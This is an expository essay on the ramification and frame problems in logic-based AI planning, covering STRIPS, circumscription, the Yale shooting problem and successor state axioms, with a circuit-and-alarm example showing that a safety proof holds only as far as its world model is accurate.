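# The ramification problem: how formal planning models represent the indirect effects of actions, and what follows for verified AI plans

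## Actions, states and what it means to prove a plan safe

In artificial intelligence, the ramification problem is the problem of predicting an action's indirect effects. Flipping a light switch directly changes only the position of the switch. The light comes on because of how the switch connects to other things. People who describe actions formally for a computer would like to write down only the direct change and let the computer work out the rest from general facts about the world. The computer also has to conclude that nearly everything else, such as the colour of the walls, stays the same. Doing both at once turned out to be hard, and researchers in logic-based AI worked on it for decades. In that tradition, which John McCarthy began in the late 1950s, programs reason from sentences in a formal language.

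The problem matters for safety because people use such descriptions to prove things about plans. If a computer can derive every consequence of a plan in a formal model of the world, it can also check that none is a disaster. But the check covers only the consequences that follow from the model, and long chains of indirect effects are hard to foresee when building one.

### States, actions and plans

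A formal model of action begins with a list of fluents, which are propositions or quantities whose values can change when someone performs an action. "The first switch is closed" is a fluent, and so is the temperature of a room. A state assigns a value to every fluent, and so describes the part of the world that the model covers at one moment. With n true-or-false fluents there are 2ⁿ states, some of which describe situations that cannot occur. The modeller rules those out with state constraints, which are formulas that must be true in every possible state.

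An action has a precondition, which must be true before anyone can perform it, and a direct effect, which is the change written into the action's description. Thielscher (1997), in *Ramification and Causality*, packs these into an "action law" made up of a condition C, the name of the action and an effect E, where C and E mention the same fluents. The law applies in a state S if S contains everything in C. The new state is then

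(S \ C) ∪ E

The new state is the old state with the old values listed in C removed, the new values listed in E added, and everything else copied unchanged. The copying relies on inertia, the assumption that a fluent keeps its value unless something in the model changes it.

A plan is a sequence of actions. From a starting state s₀, the first action leads to s₁, the next to s₂, and so on to a final state sₙ. A goal is a condition on the final state, whereas a safety specification is a condition on every state along the way. A driver achieves the goal of reaching the station if the car ends up there, but meets the specification "never exceed the speed limit" only if the car stays within the limit for the whole trip.

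A world model is a formal description of how actions change the world. A safety proof shows that no state the plan reaches in the world model violates the specification. In the simplest setting, the world changes only when the actor acts, each action has exactly one outcome, and the actor knows the starting state. The proof can then consist of computing each state in turn and checking it against the specification. The example below keeps to this setting, so neither chance nor incomplete knowledge of the starting state can explain what goes wrong in it.

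### The frame, ramification and qualification problems

Copying "everything else" across looks innocent when states are sets and an action edits a set. In ordinary logic nothing does the copying. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* has somebody paint a red object blue and then move it from the house to the garden. There are two rules: painting gives an object its new colour, and moving gives it its new position. Any reader concludes that the object is now blue and in the garden. From the two rules, classical logic yields only that it is in the garden, since neither rule excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour. The frame problem is how to say what an action leaves unchanged without one axiom for every action and fluent. (The oldest remedy, a separate "frame axiom" for each such non-effect, gets long very quickly.)

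Suppose a robot takes a teacup out of a cupboard and leaves the teapot inside. If a spoon was resting in the cup, the spoon moves too, even though the description of the action mentioned only the cup. The spoon's move is an indirect effect, or ramification, meaning a change that follows from a direct effect through dependencies in the world. The ramification problem is how to derive such effects while keeping everything else unchanged. Solutions to the frame problem can conflict with this goal, because an inertia rule that keeps the teapot in the cupboard will also keep the spoon there unless something restricts the rule.

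Writing the spoon into the description of the action works for one spoon, but Thielscher gives a counting argument against doing this in general. Suppose a main switch feeds n sub-circuits, each with its own switch and bulb. To list every effect of toggling the main switch, a modeller needs a separate action law for each combination of positions of the n + 1 switches, which makes 2ⁿ⁺¹ laws. With ten sub-circuits, that is 2,048 laws for toggling one switch. In the worst case, adding a single new dependency to the model also means rewriting all of them.

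The qualification problem is how to state an action's preconditions without listing everything that could prevent it from succeeding. *Challenges for Action Theories*, a short survey by Thielscher, gives the example of a driver who wants to start her car. She does not first check the tail pipe for a potato, although one would stop the car from starting. Nobody could list all such obstacles, so she assumes that the car will start and gives up the assumption if she finds evidence against it. The evidence may be an earlier action. If somebody deliberately put a potato in the tail pipe, the car's failure to start is an indirect effect of that action, so a modeller who can handle ramifications can also handle this sort of qualification.

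The same state constraint can also give rise to either problem. Thielscher illustrates this with a turkey hunt in which only live turkeys walk. Shooting a walking turkey kills it, and the constraint yields the indirect effect that it stops walking. The same constraint makes it impossible to entice a dead turkey into walking. The formula "walking implies alive" is not enough to determine which result to expect, so the modeller must add that a change in whether the turkey is alive can affect whether it walks, but not the other way round.

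The two oversights look rather different to someone checking a plan. A forgotten qualification tends to show up as a plan that stalls, which can be dangerous too if the step that fails is pressing the brake. With a forgotten ramification, the plan can run exactly as intended but also have an effect that the model left out.

### A circuit with an alarm

Thielscher's main illustration is a small electric circuit, and with one addition it can serve as a test case for safety proofs. A battery, two switches and a bulb sit in series. The fluents sw1 and sw2 are true when the respective switch is closed, and light is true when the bulb is on. One state constraint connects them:

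light ≡ sw1 ∧ sw2

The light is on exactly when both switches are closed. An added alarm starts when the light comes on and keeps sounding after it goes out, like a detector that Thielscher attaches to a later version of the circuit. This gives a further constraint, light ⊃ alarm: if the light is on, the alarm is sounding. The implication runs in one direction only, because the alarm can also sound while the light is off. Four true-or-false fluents allow sixteen combinations of values, and seven satisfy both constraints.

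At the start, sw1 is open, sw2 is closed, and the light and the alarm are off. The goal is to have sw1 closed. The plan consists of one action, toggling sw1, which directly changes only that switch's position. The safety specification is that the alarm never sounds.

Applying the direct effect and leaving everything else unchanged gives a combination in which both switches are closed and the light is off. The first constraint forbids this, so the light comes on. The other constraint forbids the light being on while the alarm is silent, so the alarm sounds. This single step therefore leads to a state that satisfies both constraints and achieves the plan's goal but violates its specification.

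The formulas alone do not establish that closing sw1 turns on the light. The constraint would also be satisfied if the light stayed off and sw2 opened. We rule that out because we know from circuits that switches control bulbs, but the symbol ≡ does not express the direction of that influence. The causal rules that researchers developed from the 1990s onwards add the direction to the model.

The alarm sounds a moment after the light comes on, so it may be unclear whether it belongs to the same action. Thielscher informally advises that one step from state to state should cover whatever happens until someone has the chance to intervene with another action. In his longer example, a switch turns off a light, someone in the dark room runs into a chair, the chair falls into a television set, and the set implodes and triggers the fire alarm. All of this can count as one step, or the falling chair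 can have its own state if somebody could still catch it. In the circuit, nobody has time to reopen the switch before the alarm goes off, so the alarm is an indirect effect of toggling sw1. If the alarm went off a minute later, it would be a delayed effect with its own state, and a check that stopped at the plan's last action would miss it.

### The reduced model

Suppose that the person who models this circuit includes sw1 because the robot will operate it, and the alarm because the neighbours complain about it, but overlooks the second switch and the bulb, which are in another room. The reduced model then contains only the fluents sw1 and alarm. The action of toggling sw1 has the same description as before. No constraint connects the two fluents, since every connection between them runs through the light.

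In the reduced model, the initial state is "sw1 open, alarm off". Toggling sw1 changes "open" to "closed" and copies "alarm off" into the next state. Both states satisfy the specification, which completes the safety proof. The alarm is off at the start and no action in the reduced model affects it, so by induction on the length of the plan, it is off after any number of toggles. The reduced model therefore also supports a proof that every plan is safe, even though one of them does set off the alarm.

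| Fluent | Start | After the direct effect alone | True outcome | Outcome in the reduced model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sw1 | open | closed | closed | closed |
| sw2 | closed | closed | closed | not in the model |
| light | off | off | on | not in the model |
| alarm | off | off | sounding | off |

The table shows that only one of the two possible mistakes leaves a visible fault. Stopping at the direct effect in the full model leaves two closed switches and a dark bulb, which violates the constraint. The outcome in the reduced model contains no fault, and the induction is valid, so a program that checks proofs line by line would accept it.

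A better method for deriving indirect effects would not help either. Thielscher remarks in a footnote that one cannot expect to obtain an indirect effect if nothing in the formalization hints at its existence, and nothing in the reduced model does. Even a perfect solution to the ramification problem, applied to the reduced model, would give "alarm off" again.

### What a safety proof is about

A safety proof is about a model, and it applies to the world only as far as the model is accurate. People in computer science first met this limit in proofs that programs are correct. Ladkin (1996), in *Limiting Program Verification*, recounts that in 1960 the American early-warning system for ballistic missiles mistook a moonrise for a massive missile attack. Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, asked what it would have meant if someone had proven that system correct. He answered that the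 proof would not have been enough, because a program proven correct may still fail to do what its makers intend. If a specification of incoming radar signals omits the moon, a program can satisfy the specification and still report an attack when the moon rises. The safety researcher Nancy Leveson wrote, in a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight, that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models".

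People who verify programs have mostly agreed with this, and have objected chiefly when critics accused them of promising more. But a proof about a model is not worth little just because every model leaves something out. The reduced model leaves out the colour of the switches as well as the light, and leaving out the colour does no harm to the proof. Even leaving out sw2 is harmless in some circumstances. If sw2 had been open at the start and nobody had ever touched it, the bulb could not have come on, the alarm would have stayed silent however often the robot toggled sw1, and the conclusion of the safety proof would have been true of the world. The reduced model and the proof would have been exactly the same.

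So nobody can tell from the proof or the model whether the alarm will sound, because that depends on variables the model omits. What must be true of those variables for the proof to hold?

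## 1969 to 1986: frame axioms, STRIPS and the default that nothing else changes

The proof about the reduced model works only if toggling sw1 leaves the alarm unchanged. In the earliest formalism that researchers still use for this, the modeller had to write that premise as an axiom. Later methods didn't require the modeller to write it, but they also made the premise harder to see.

### Effect axioms and frame axioms

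John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes set out the situation calculus in 1969, building on an earlier version by McCarthy. They defined a situation as the complete state of the universe at one instant. Nobody can describe a situation completely, so a reasoner has only some facts about it. A fluent is a function of the situation. For example, alarm(s) is true if the alarm is sounding in situation s. The term result(a, s) stands for the situation that follows when someone performs action a in s.

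If "toggle" is the action of toggling the first switch, its effect axiom is

sw1(result(toggle, s)) ≡ ¬sw1(s)

After the action, the switch is closed exactly if it was open before. Nothing about the alarm follows from this, so a proof that it stays silent needs a frame axiom:

alarm(result(toggle, s)) ≡ alarm(s)

McCarthy and Hayes tried to prove that a person can start a conversation by looking up a number in the telephone book and dialling it. Their premises did not imply that the caller still has a telephone after looking up the number, or that the other person is still at home. They fixed the proof by adding both facts to the axiom about looking up numbers, but admitted that the fix was ad hoc and noted that n actions and m fluents might require mn such conditions.

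A model with 50 actions and 100 fluents has 5,000 action-fluent pairs. If each action changes two fluents, 100 pairs need an effect axiom and the other 4,900 need a frame axiom. Adding a fluent can require another 50 axioms, nearly all of them stating that an action leaves the new fluent unchanged.

The list is tedious, but every entry is a claim that somebody can read and dispute. The reduced model has one action and two fluents, so it needs a single frame axiom, the one about the alarm shown above. That axiom is false of the real circuit. An electrician who read it might well ask what else is on the wire. (With 4,900 of them to read, she might not.)

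McCarthy and Hayes also sketched a solution based on programming languages, where assigning a new value to one variable leaves the others unchanged. A modeller could likewise describe an action by the fluents it changes and presume that the rest stay the same. McCarthy and Hayes noted that parts of a situation that change independently in some circumstances are dependent in others, which is an early form of the ramification problem, but they did not pursue it.

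### The STRIPS update rule

Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, used much the same idea in a planner meant for a Stanford Research Institute robot that pushed boxes between rooms. Cordell Green had already written a program that planned entirely by proving theorems in the situation calculus, but the frame problem kept it from solving anything nontrivial. STRIPS uses its theorem prover only within a single state, to check whether an action's precondition or the goal follows from the formulas describing that state. It moves from one state to the next by editing the description.

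An action description in STRIPS, which Fikes and Nilsson call an operator, has a precondition, a delete list and an add list. If S is the set of formulas describing the current state, D the delete list and A the add list, the next description is

(S \ D) ∪ A

This is the same edit as in Thielscher's action laws. Fikes and Nilsson illustrate it with an operator for pushing object k from place m to place n, where ATR gives the robot's position and AT an object's:

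| Part of push(k, m, n) | Formulas |
|---|---|
| Precondition | ATR(m) ∧ AT(k, m) |
| Delete list | ATR(m), AT(k, m) |
| Add list | ATR(n), AT(k, n) |

Suppose the robot and box B are at b, and box C is at c. The state is {ATR(b), AT(B, b), AT(C, c)}. To push B from b to a, the program confirms that the precondition is true, removes ATR(b) and AT(B, b), and adds ATR(a) and AT(B, a). The new state is {ATR(a), AT(B, a), AT(C, c)}. Box C stays at c because its location is on neither the delete list nor the add list. For the same reason, if a lamp stood on box B, the program would still record the lamp at b, even though it would have moved to a with the box.

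The 50 actions in the count above now need 50 operator descriptions and no frame axioms. McCarthy (1985), in *Formalization of STRIPS in Situation Calculus*, showed that one axiom can express the whole rule. Leaving aside actions whose precondition is false, which change nothing, it amounts to this:

db(p, result(a, s)) ≡ add(p, a, s) ∨ (db(p, s) ∧ ¬deleted(p, a, s))

Here db(p, s) means that proposition p is in the database describing situation s. After an action, a proposition is in the database if and only if the action adds it, or it was already there and the action does not delete it. The axiom covers every proposition because p is a variable.

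Two decades later, in *STRIPS, a retrospective*, Fikes and Nilsson (1993) acknowledged that the rule was "ad hoc". They had adopted it because they needed a working planner and logicians had no theory of defaults to offer. The rule rests on what they call the STRIPS assumption, that an operator affects only what its two lists explicitly mention. They also assumed that nothing changes except through the planned actions.

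The robot often ended up in a state that the planner had not expected, so the researchers added a program to monitor execution. After each step, it checked only the sentences that had to be true for the rest of the plan to succeed. This makes sense for a robot that moves boxes, since most facts about a room don't affect that task. It would not have helped with the circuit, where the goal is a closed switch. The monitor would find the switch closed and report success while the alarm was sounding.

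### When an operator description is sound

In the same retrospective Fikes and Nilsson call their solution to the frame problem "vague and flawed", and refer readers to Vladimir Lifschitz for a satisfactory account of what STRIPS descriptions mean. Lifschitz's paper *On the Semantics of STRIPS* (1986) compares an operator description with the action it is supposed to describe. Let f be that action, understood as a function from each state in which it is possible to the state that results. The description is sound relative to f if three things are true of every state s that satisfies the precondition:

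- f is possible in s;
- every atom that is true in s and not on the delete list is still true in f(s);
- every formula on the add list is true in f(s).

An atom is a basic fact such as AT(C, c), with no "and", "or" or "not" in it. Without the restriction to atoms, the second condition would be unworkable, because the delete list would have to include every compound formula that the action makes false. When the robot leaves b, for example, "the robot is at b and box C is at c" becomes false, and so do endlessly many other compounds. In *Theory Lifschitz_Consistency*, a version of the result for the proof-checking program Isabelle, formulas on the add list must also be atoms.

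The theorem extends soundness from single operators to plans. If the initial description is true of the initial state and every operator is sound, then the real actions can be carried out in the planned order, and the final description is true of the resulting state. The proof is by induction on the length of the plan, like the one about the alarm.

A safety proof needs conditions on false atoms as well as true ones. "The alarm is not sounding" means that an atom is false, and planners now usually treat any atom missing from the state as false. *Theory Lifschitz_Consistency* therefore includes matching conditions for false atoms. An atom that is false before the action and not on the add list must stay false, and an atom that the action deletes without adding back must become false. The operator in the reduced model violates the first condition when sw2 is closed, because the alarm starts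 sounding even though "alarm" is not on the add list. If sw2 were permanently open, the same operator would satisfy that condition, so an operator's add and delete lists alone do not determine whether it is sound.

Treating missing atoms as false slightly limits the modeller, who can no longer use deletion to express doubt. Fikes and Nilsson had described the delete list as holding formulas that *might* no longer be true. A modeller who was unsure about the alarm could therefore have put an atom "silent" on the delete list and added nothing. STRIPS would then have been unable to prove that the alarm was silent, and the safety proof would have failed, as it should.

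### Derived facts

Suppose box B₁ is at location a and box B₂ is beside it. From the two positions, the program can derive NEXTTO(B₁, B₂) and store it in the state. Then the robot pushes B₁ across the room. The push operator deletes the old position of B₁, but NEXTTO(B₁, B₂) is not on its delete list, so the program copies it into the new state. This breaks the second of Lifschitz's conditions, since an atom that was true and not on the delete list has become false.

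Fikes and Nilsson had noticed the difficulty. They chose a set of primitive predicates, such as AT and ATR, and had operators add and delete only those. Every derived formula has to carry a record of the primitive formulas it depends on, and the program stops using it when one of them is deleted. In the circuit, a modeller could make the switches primitive and let the theorem prover derive the light from light ≡ sw1 ∧ sw2. So STRIPS could produce indirect effects that are fixed entirely by the current values of the primitive fluents. It could not derive the alarm from the switches, because the alarm keeps sounding after the light goes out, so the current switch positions don't determine whether it is on. The modeller has to make the alarm primitive and write its changes into the operators.

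McCarthy reports a more general observation by Lifschitz that adding a true proposition to a working STRIPS database can make it inconsistent later, unless some operator deletes the proposition when it stops being true. In ordinary logic, an extra true premise is harmless. Suppose both switches in the full circuit are closed, and the database stores "light" as a fact without recording what it depends on. If sw1 is then opened, the database contains "light", "sw1 is open" and the constraint that the light is on only if both switches are closed. These contradict each other, and in classical logic every sentence follows from a contradiction, including "the alarm is silent". McCarthy considered this instability a defect of any system that updates its beliefs by means other than deduction.

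### Conditional effects in ADL

A STRIPS operator has the same add and delete lists wherever it applies, but closing sw1 turns on the light only if sw2 is closed. A modeller who wants the light on the add list therefore needs two operators for one movement of the hand, one for each position of sw2. Pednault (1989), in *ADL*, proposed a language between STRIPS and the situation calculus that avoids this by allowing conditional effects. Each consists of a condition on the state before the action and an effect that occurs if the condition is true:

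| Part of close-sw1 | Content |
|---|---|
| Precondition | sw1 is open |
| Effect | sw1 is closed |
| Effect when sw2 is closed | the light is on and the alarm is sounding |

ADL also allows effects on all objects of some kind. In a standard example, moving a briefcase also moves every object inside it, and the same kind of effect would move the spoon with the teacup. The language also keeps a clear meaning in logic. According to *On the Relative Expressiveness of ADL and Golog*, Claßen and colleagues showed in 2007 that applying an action written in the ADL part of today's standard planning language, which differs somewhat from Pednault's original, amounts to working out the next situation in the situation calculus. But the modeller still has to know that an action affects the spoon or the alarm, and has to include that effect in the action's description.

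### Circumscription

McCarthy wanted to state the default itself, "nothing else changes", in logic. Ordinary logic is unsuitable because it is monotonic, meaning that whatever follows from some premises still follows when more are added. New information can overturn a conclusion drawn from the default. For example, a person who concludes that the alarm will stay silent should drop that conclusion on hearing about the second switch.

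In 1980 McCarthy, in *Circumscription*, offered a rule for such conclusions. Let A(P) be a sentence that contains a predicate P. Circumscribing P means that one may also assume, for any predicate Φ that one can write down,

[A(Φ) ∧ ∀x(Φ(x) ⊃ P(x))] ⊃ ∀x(P(x) ⊃ Φ(x))

Circumscribing a predicate P in a sentence A in effect limits P to as few things as A permits. Formally, if a predicate Φ meets every requirement that A places on P, and everything that is Φ is also P, then everything that is P is also Φ. For example, given only that a, b and c are blocks, we can conclude by circumscription that there are no other blocks. That conclusion no longer follows if we add that d is a block. Given only that a is a block or b is a block, we can conclude that one of them is the only block, but not which.

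In 1980 McCarthy mostly applied the rule to things that might prevent an action. By 1986 he was using it to replace frame axioms, with a predicate "ab" for "abnormal". Simplified, the default is one axiom for all actions and fluents:

¬ab(f, a, s) ⊃ (holds(f, result(a, s)) ≡ holds(f, s))

A fluent f keeps its value unless it is abnormal with respect to action a in situation s. One then minimises the abnormality predicate, ab. In the reduced model, the effect axiom forces sw1 to be abnormal when someone toggles it, but nothing forces the alarm to be abnormal, so it stays silent. The old frame axiom gave the same answer, but the two approaches differ if somebody adds that sw2 is closed and that toggling sw1 starts the alarm when sw2 is closed. This new information contradicts the old frame axiom, whereas the default allows the alarm to become another abnormal fluent. McCarthy proposed something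 like this in 1980, when he suggested that circumscription might suit a world in which some blocks are attached to others, so that everything stays where it was unless one can prove that it moves.

McCarthy wrote that conclusions from circumscription are "conjectures that A includes all the relevant facts". One can treat circumscription as a rule of inference in a puzzle, where by convention nothing unmentioned matters. In real life it is a rule of conjecture, and a cautious program might look for further facts before acting on its plan. He also pointed out that the result depends on which predicates are used to state the facts.

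He did not think probabilities would get around this, because people settle on the normal reading of a situation before they think of the odd possibilities, so those possibilities are usually not in the sample space. That seems right about the second switch, at least, since nobody assigns a probability to a fluent they have not thought of.

The 1986 version soon ran into difficulty as a treatment of the frame problem. In the Yale shooting problem, an example about a gun, minimising abnormality fails to rule out the wrong outcome.

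### What STRIPS gave up

In the situation calculus, a modeller can write light ≡ sw1 ∧ sw2 once, and it applies to every action that affects either switch. The STRIPS update rule does not use such sentences, so the modeller has to write each dependency into every operator that could trigger it, except where the theorem prover can rederive the affected facts from the primitive ones. Fikes and Nilsson were already doing this in 1971. Their operator for driving the robot somewhere deletes the record of which direction the robot was facing, because driving turns it.

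For the circuit, the modeller has to add the light and the alarm as effects of closing either switch, sw1 or sw2, on the condition that the other is closed. The operators for opening the switches must delete the light and leave the alarm unchanged. Wiring a fan in parallel with the bulb would require changing all four operators, which is the rewriting that Thielscher warned of.

An effect can therefore be missing even when the model contains every relevant fluent. Suppose the modeller includes both switches, the light and the alarm, and writes the operator for closing sw1 correctly, but forgets the conditional effect of closing sw2. If sw1 is closed and sw2 is open, the plan "close sw2" leads to a state in which both switches are closed but the light and the alarm are off. The mistake goes undetected unless the modeller has kept the constraint and checks each new state against it, because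 STRIPS represents a forgotten effect in the same way as a real absence of effect.

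## 1986 to 1991: the Yale shooting problem and the premise that effects are fully listed

McCarthy's default, that a fluent keeps its value unless it is abnormal, seemed to make frame axioms unnecessary for reasoning in logic. Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott at Yale University tried it on a story with three actions and did not get the obvious answer. By 1991, the repairs had led to a method that works in ordinary logic. The method requires the completeness assumption, the premise that the model lists every way a fluent can change.

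### Load, wait, shoot

In the story, somebody loads a gun, waits for a while and then shoots a person whom later authors named Fred. Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, wrote it down in four axioms:

1. holds(alive, S₀)
2. holds(loaded, result(load, s))
3. holds(loaded, s) ⊃ ab(alive, shoot, s) ∧ holds(dead, result(shoot, s))
4. holds(f, s) ∧ ¬ab(f, a, s) ⊃ holds(f, result(a, s))

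Fred is alive at the start, and loading the gun makes it loaded. Shooting with a loaded gun kills him, which makes "alive" abnormal with respect to that action. Axiom 4 is the default. No axiom makes any fluent abnormal with respect to waiting, since nothing of interest is supposed to happen during it. S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the situations after loading, waiting and shooting, respectively. The question is whether Fred is alive in S₃.

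The axioms have a model in which everything goes as expected and another in which the gun unloads itself:

| | Intended model | Rival model |
|---|---|---|
| S₁, after loading | alive, loaded | alive, loaded |
| S₂, after waiting | alive, loaded | alive, not loaded |
| S₃, after shooting | dead, loaded | alive, not loaded |
| Abnormality among the actions performed | alive, when shooting in S₂ | loaded, when waiting in S₁ |

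Circumscription keeps only the models whose set of abnormalities is minimal, meaning that no other model's set is a proper subset of it. Every model has at least one abnormality, because if loading and waiting are both normal, the gun is loaded in S₂, and axiom 3 then makes the shot abnormal. The two models in the table have one abnormality each, and neither set contains the other, so both models are minimal. The circumscribed axioms entail whatever is true in both, so all they entail about Fred in S₃ is that he is alive or dead.

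We get the intended model by starting at S₀ and assuming at each step that things are normal, until the loaded gun forces an exception. Working backwards from the shot gives the rival model. If we first assume that the shot is normal, Fred survives it, so the gun can't have been loaded when it was fired and must have become unloaded during the wait.

Hanks and McDermott got the same two answers from Raymond Reiter's default logic and from McDermott's own nonmonotonic logic, and again after replacing the situation calculus with a different logic of time. They objected to getting two answers because everybody knows which one is right in the gun example. They did not object to multiple answers in cases like Nixon's, where it is hard to see what a logic should conclude because he is both a Quaker and a Republican, and Quakers are typically pacifists while Republicans typically are not.

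How much this harms a safety proof depends on what a program does when there are two minimal models. Suppose the full circuit has correct effect axioms for the light and the alarm, and the robot waits a moment before toggling sw1. In one minimal model, sw2 opens by itself during the wait and the alarm stays silent. A program that accepts only what is true in every minimal model can no longer predict the alarm, but it can't prove that the alarm stays silent either. Reiter, however, thought of default reasoning as selecting one consistent set of conclusions and reasoning within it until new information forces a change. A program that worked this way could select the model in which sw2 opens by itself and declare the plan safe. Preferring the model with the fewest abnormalities would be worse, because the wrong model has two (sw2 during the wait, sw1 during the toggle) and the right one has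 three (sw1, the light and the alarm).

### Two repairs to minimisation

Yoav Shoham, also at Yale, proposed to prefer models in which abnormalities happen as late as possible. The rival model has an abnormality in S₁, while the intended model has none until S₂, so the intended model is preferred. Shoham's logic minimises what is known about each situation instead of what is true in it, and he showed that a restricted class of theories then has a unique preferred model. Vladimir Lifschitz built a similar ordering into circumscription by minimising abnormality at one point at a time, earlier points first.

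Hanks and McDermott granted that this gives the right answer for the gun, but noted that if several years passed before the shot, one might reasonably assume that the gun was no longer loaded. They also objected that circumscription was supposed to be a general device for minimising predicates in just the right way. If somebody first has to work out which models are right and then find an axiom that selects them, they argued, the real theory is the choice of models and the axiom adds nothing to it.

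Preferring late abnormalities also goes wrong in reasoning backwards. Baker and Ginsberg (1989), in *Temporal Projection and Explanation*, discuss a "murder mystery" in which we know only that Fred was alive, that somebody fired a gun and then waited, and that Fred was dead afterwards. The natural conclusion is that the gun was loaded. Chronological minimisation instead prefers the explanation that the gun was empty and Fred died suddenly during the wait, because this makes the abnormal event happen later. An investigator who used it to find which action caused an accident would tend to blame the last one.

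In 1991 Andrew Baker published a repair that does not depend on the order of events. When comparing two models, he held fixed the facts about each situation, such as whether the gun is loaded in it, and let the outcomes of actions vary, so that waiting in S₁ can lead to different situations in different models. He also added an axiom that a situation exists for every possible combination of fluent values.

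In the rival model, waiting leads to a situation where Fred is alive and the gun is empty. There is also a situation where Fred is alive and the gun is loaded. If waiting leads there instead, the wait is no longer abnormal. This change adds no other abnormality, because axiom 3 already makes a shot abnormal in every situation with a loaded gun, including situations that the story never reaches. The rival model is therefore not minimal. If the starting situation may vary too, the same reasoning implies that the gun is loaded in the murder mystery.

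The extra axiom matters because, without it, a model might contain no situation in which Fred is dead and the gun is still loaded. Shooting him would then have to empty the gun as well, and minimisation would allow this as an effect of shooting. The method also handles uncertain effects badly. If the axioms imply only that a tossed coin lands heads or tails, minimisation yields the conclusion that a coin lying heads up will land heads up, since that involves no change.

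Neither repair changes the result in the reduced model, because nothing there makes the alarm abnormal. Shoham and Baker were trying to make logic yield the conclusions the modeller expected, and the modeller who forgot the second switch expected the alarm to stay silent.

### Explanation closure

Andrew Haas suggested in 1987 that the modeller should write down what can change a fluent, and drop minimisation altogether. Schubert (1990), in *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, developed the idea and called such axioms explanation closure axioms, because each gives a complete list of possible explanations for a change. With do(a, s) for result(a, s), as most later work writes it, a robot's grip on an object x has the closure axiom

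holding(x, s) ∧ ¬holding(x, do(a, s)) ⊃ a = putdown(x) ∨ a = drop(x)

Suppose an axiom states that if the robot stops holding something, it must have put it down or dropped it. The robot picks up a box and walks across the room. If it were no longer holding the box, walking would have to be the same action as putting down or dropping, but another axiom states that actions with different names are different. So the robot is still holding the box. This follows by ordinary deduction, without a default assumption, and the single axiom about holding replaces separate frame axioms for walking, painting and every other action that doesn't affect what the robot is holding.

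*Explanation Closure, Action Closure, and the Sandewall Test Suite* (Schubert, 1994) avoids the Yale shooting problem by assuming that a loaded gun becomes unloaded only if somebody fires, unloads or spins it. In its example, Joe loads the gun between times 4 and 6, fires it between times 10 and 12, and does nothing else. The gun is therefore still loaded at time 10, and the shot is fatal.

That proof needs a separate premise that the list of Joe's actions is complete, which Schubert calls action closure. He defends it by considering who supplies the list. A storyteller would have mentioned it if Joe had unloaded the gun. If the story adds that "another action either did or did not take place" while Joe waited, readers begin to doubt that the gun is loaded, even though the added sentence is a tautology. Someone making a plan can go further and arrange to be the only agent around. This is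 sensible, but it doesn't help with the alarm, because locking the door keeps other people away from sw2 without affecting the wire.

Schubert also insisted that a closure axiom states a fact about the domain, which we can't in general infer from the effect axioms. Suppose a dropped object breaks if it is fragile, and we don't know whether a particular cup is fragile. If someone drops the cup, we shouldn't conclude either that it will break or that it won't. The closure axiom "if something breaks, somebody dropped it" leaves both possibilities open. Minimising abnormality would instead lead us to predict that the dropped cup stays whole, and therefore to conclude that it was never fragile.

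His other example is closer to a safety proof. A robot has to get next to one window without being next to the adjacent one. The only effect its axioms list for going to the first window is that the robot is then next to that window. If we assume the list is complete, it follows that the robot won't be next to the second window, although it could easily end up standing between the two. To show the danger of that assumption, Schubert adds a sniper across the street, with the blinds drawn on the first window and open on the second. His own closure axiom is weaker. It states that the robot comes to be next to an object only if it goes next to something that is not remote from that object. This is enough to prove that the robot won't end up beside a window at the far end of the building, but not whether it will end up beside the adjacent one.

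### Successor state axioms

Reiter had a method for cases where the effect axioms *are* complete. Reiter (1991), in *The Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, described it in his subtitle as "A Simple Solution (Sometimes)". It gives each fluent F one successor state axiom:

F(do(a, s)) ≡ γ⁺(a, s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(a, s))

Here γ⁺ stands for the conditions under which action a makes F true, and γ⁻ for those under which it makes F false. F is true after an action if and only if either the action made it true, or it was already true and the action did not make it false. This axiom has the same form as McCarthy's axiom for STRIPS, but it describes the world rather than the contents of a database after an update.

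To derive the axiom for "loaded", start with the effects. Loading makes the gun loaded, and (as in Schubert's version of the story) unloading it or firing it makes it not loaded. Collected into one formula for each direction, these become

a = load ⊃ loaded(do(a, s))

a = unload ∨ a = shoot ⊃ ¬loaded(do(a, s))

The left-hand sides are γ⁺ and γ⁻. So far nothing follows about waiting. Now assume that these are the only ways in which "loaded" can change:

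¬loaded(s) ∧ loaded(do(a, s)) ⊃ a = load

loaded(s) ∧ ¬loaded(do(a, s)) ⊃ a = unload ∨ a = shoot

These are explanation closure axioms, but the modeller did not have to investigate anything to get them, since they are just the effect axioms turned around. As long as no action makes the gun both loaded and unloaded, the four formulas together are equivalent to

loaded(do(a, s)) ≡ a = load ∨ (loaded(s) ∧ a ≠ unload ∧ a ≠ shoot)

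The only step in this derivation that is not mechanical is the decision to reverse the effect axioms. This step rests on the premise that the known effect axioms characterise all the ways the changes of interest can come about, which Schubert calls the Generalized Completeness Assumption. He kept his own effect axioms and closure axioms separate because he thought the assumption fails in realistically complex domains, and even in some simple ones.

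When the premise is true, the previous section's model with 50 actions and 100 fluents needs only 100 successor state axioms instead of 4,900 frame axioms. Thielscher (1998), in *Towards State Update Axioms*, calls this an optimal solution to the representational part of the frame problem. It helps less with inference, because a program computing the complete next state still has to work through all 100 axioms, most of which just give the old value. STRIPS avoids that work by copying unchanged facts. Schubert proved that, for questions about what his robot is holding, copying gives exactly the answers that follow from the closure axioms, so the ad hoc rule of 1971 is logically justified wherever such axioms are true.

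### Regression

Successor state axioms also provide a way to answer questions about the end of a plan by looking only at its beginning. The left side of each axiom is about the situation after an action and the right side is about the situation before it, so one can replace the former with the latter. This is called regression. If nothing can revive Fred, the axiom for "alive" is

alive(do(a, s)) ≡ alive(s) ∧ ¬(a = shoot ∧ loaded(s))

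Is he alive after the gun has been loaded, the wait is over and the shot fired? The last action is the shot, so one step of regression turns alive(do(shoot, S₂)) into

alive(S₂) ∧ ¬loaded(S₂)

Fred survives only if he was alive before the shot and the gun was empty. Waiting appears in neither axiom, so regressing through the wait gives the same formula about S₁, the situation just after loading. Loading makes loaded(S₁) true, so the formula is false and Fred is dead. No rival model exists, because the axiom for "loaded" doesn't allow the gun to become unloaded during the wait. Reiter proved that regression is sound and complete for theories of this kind.

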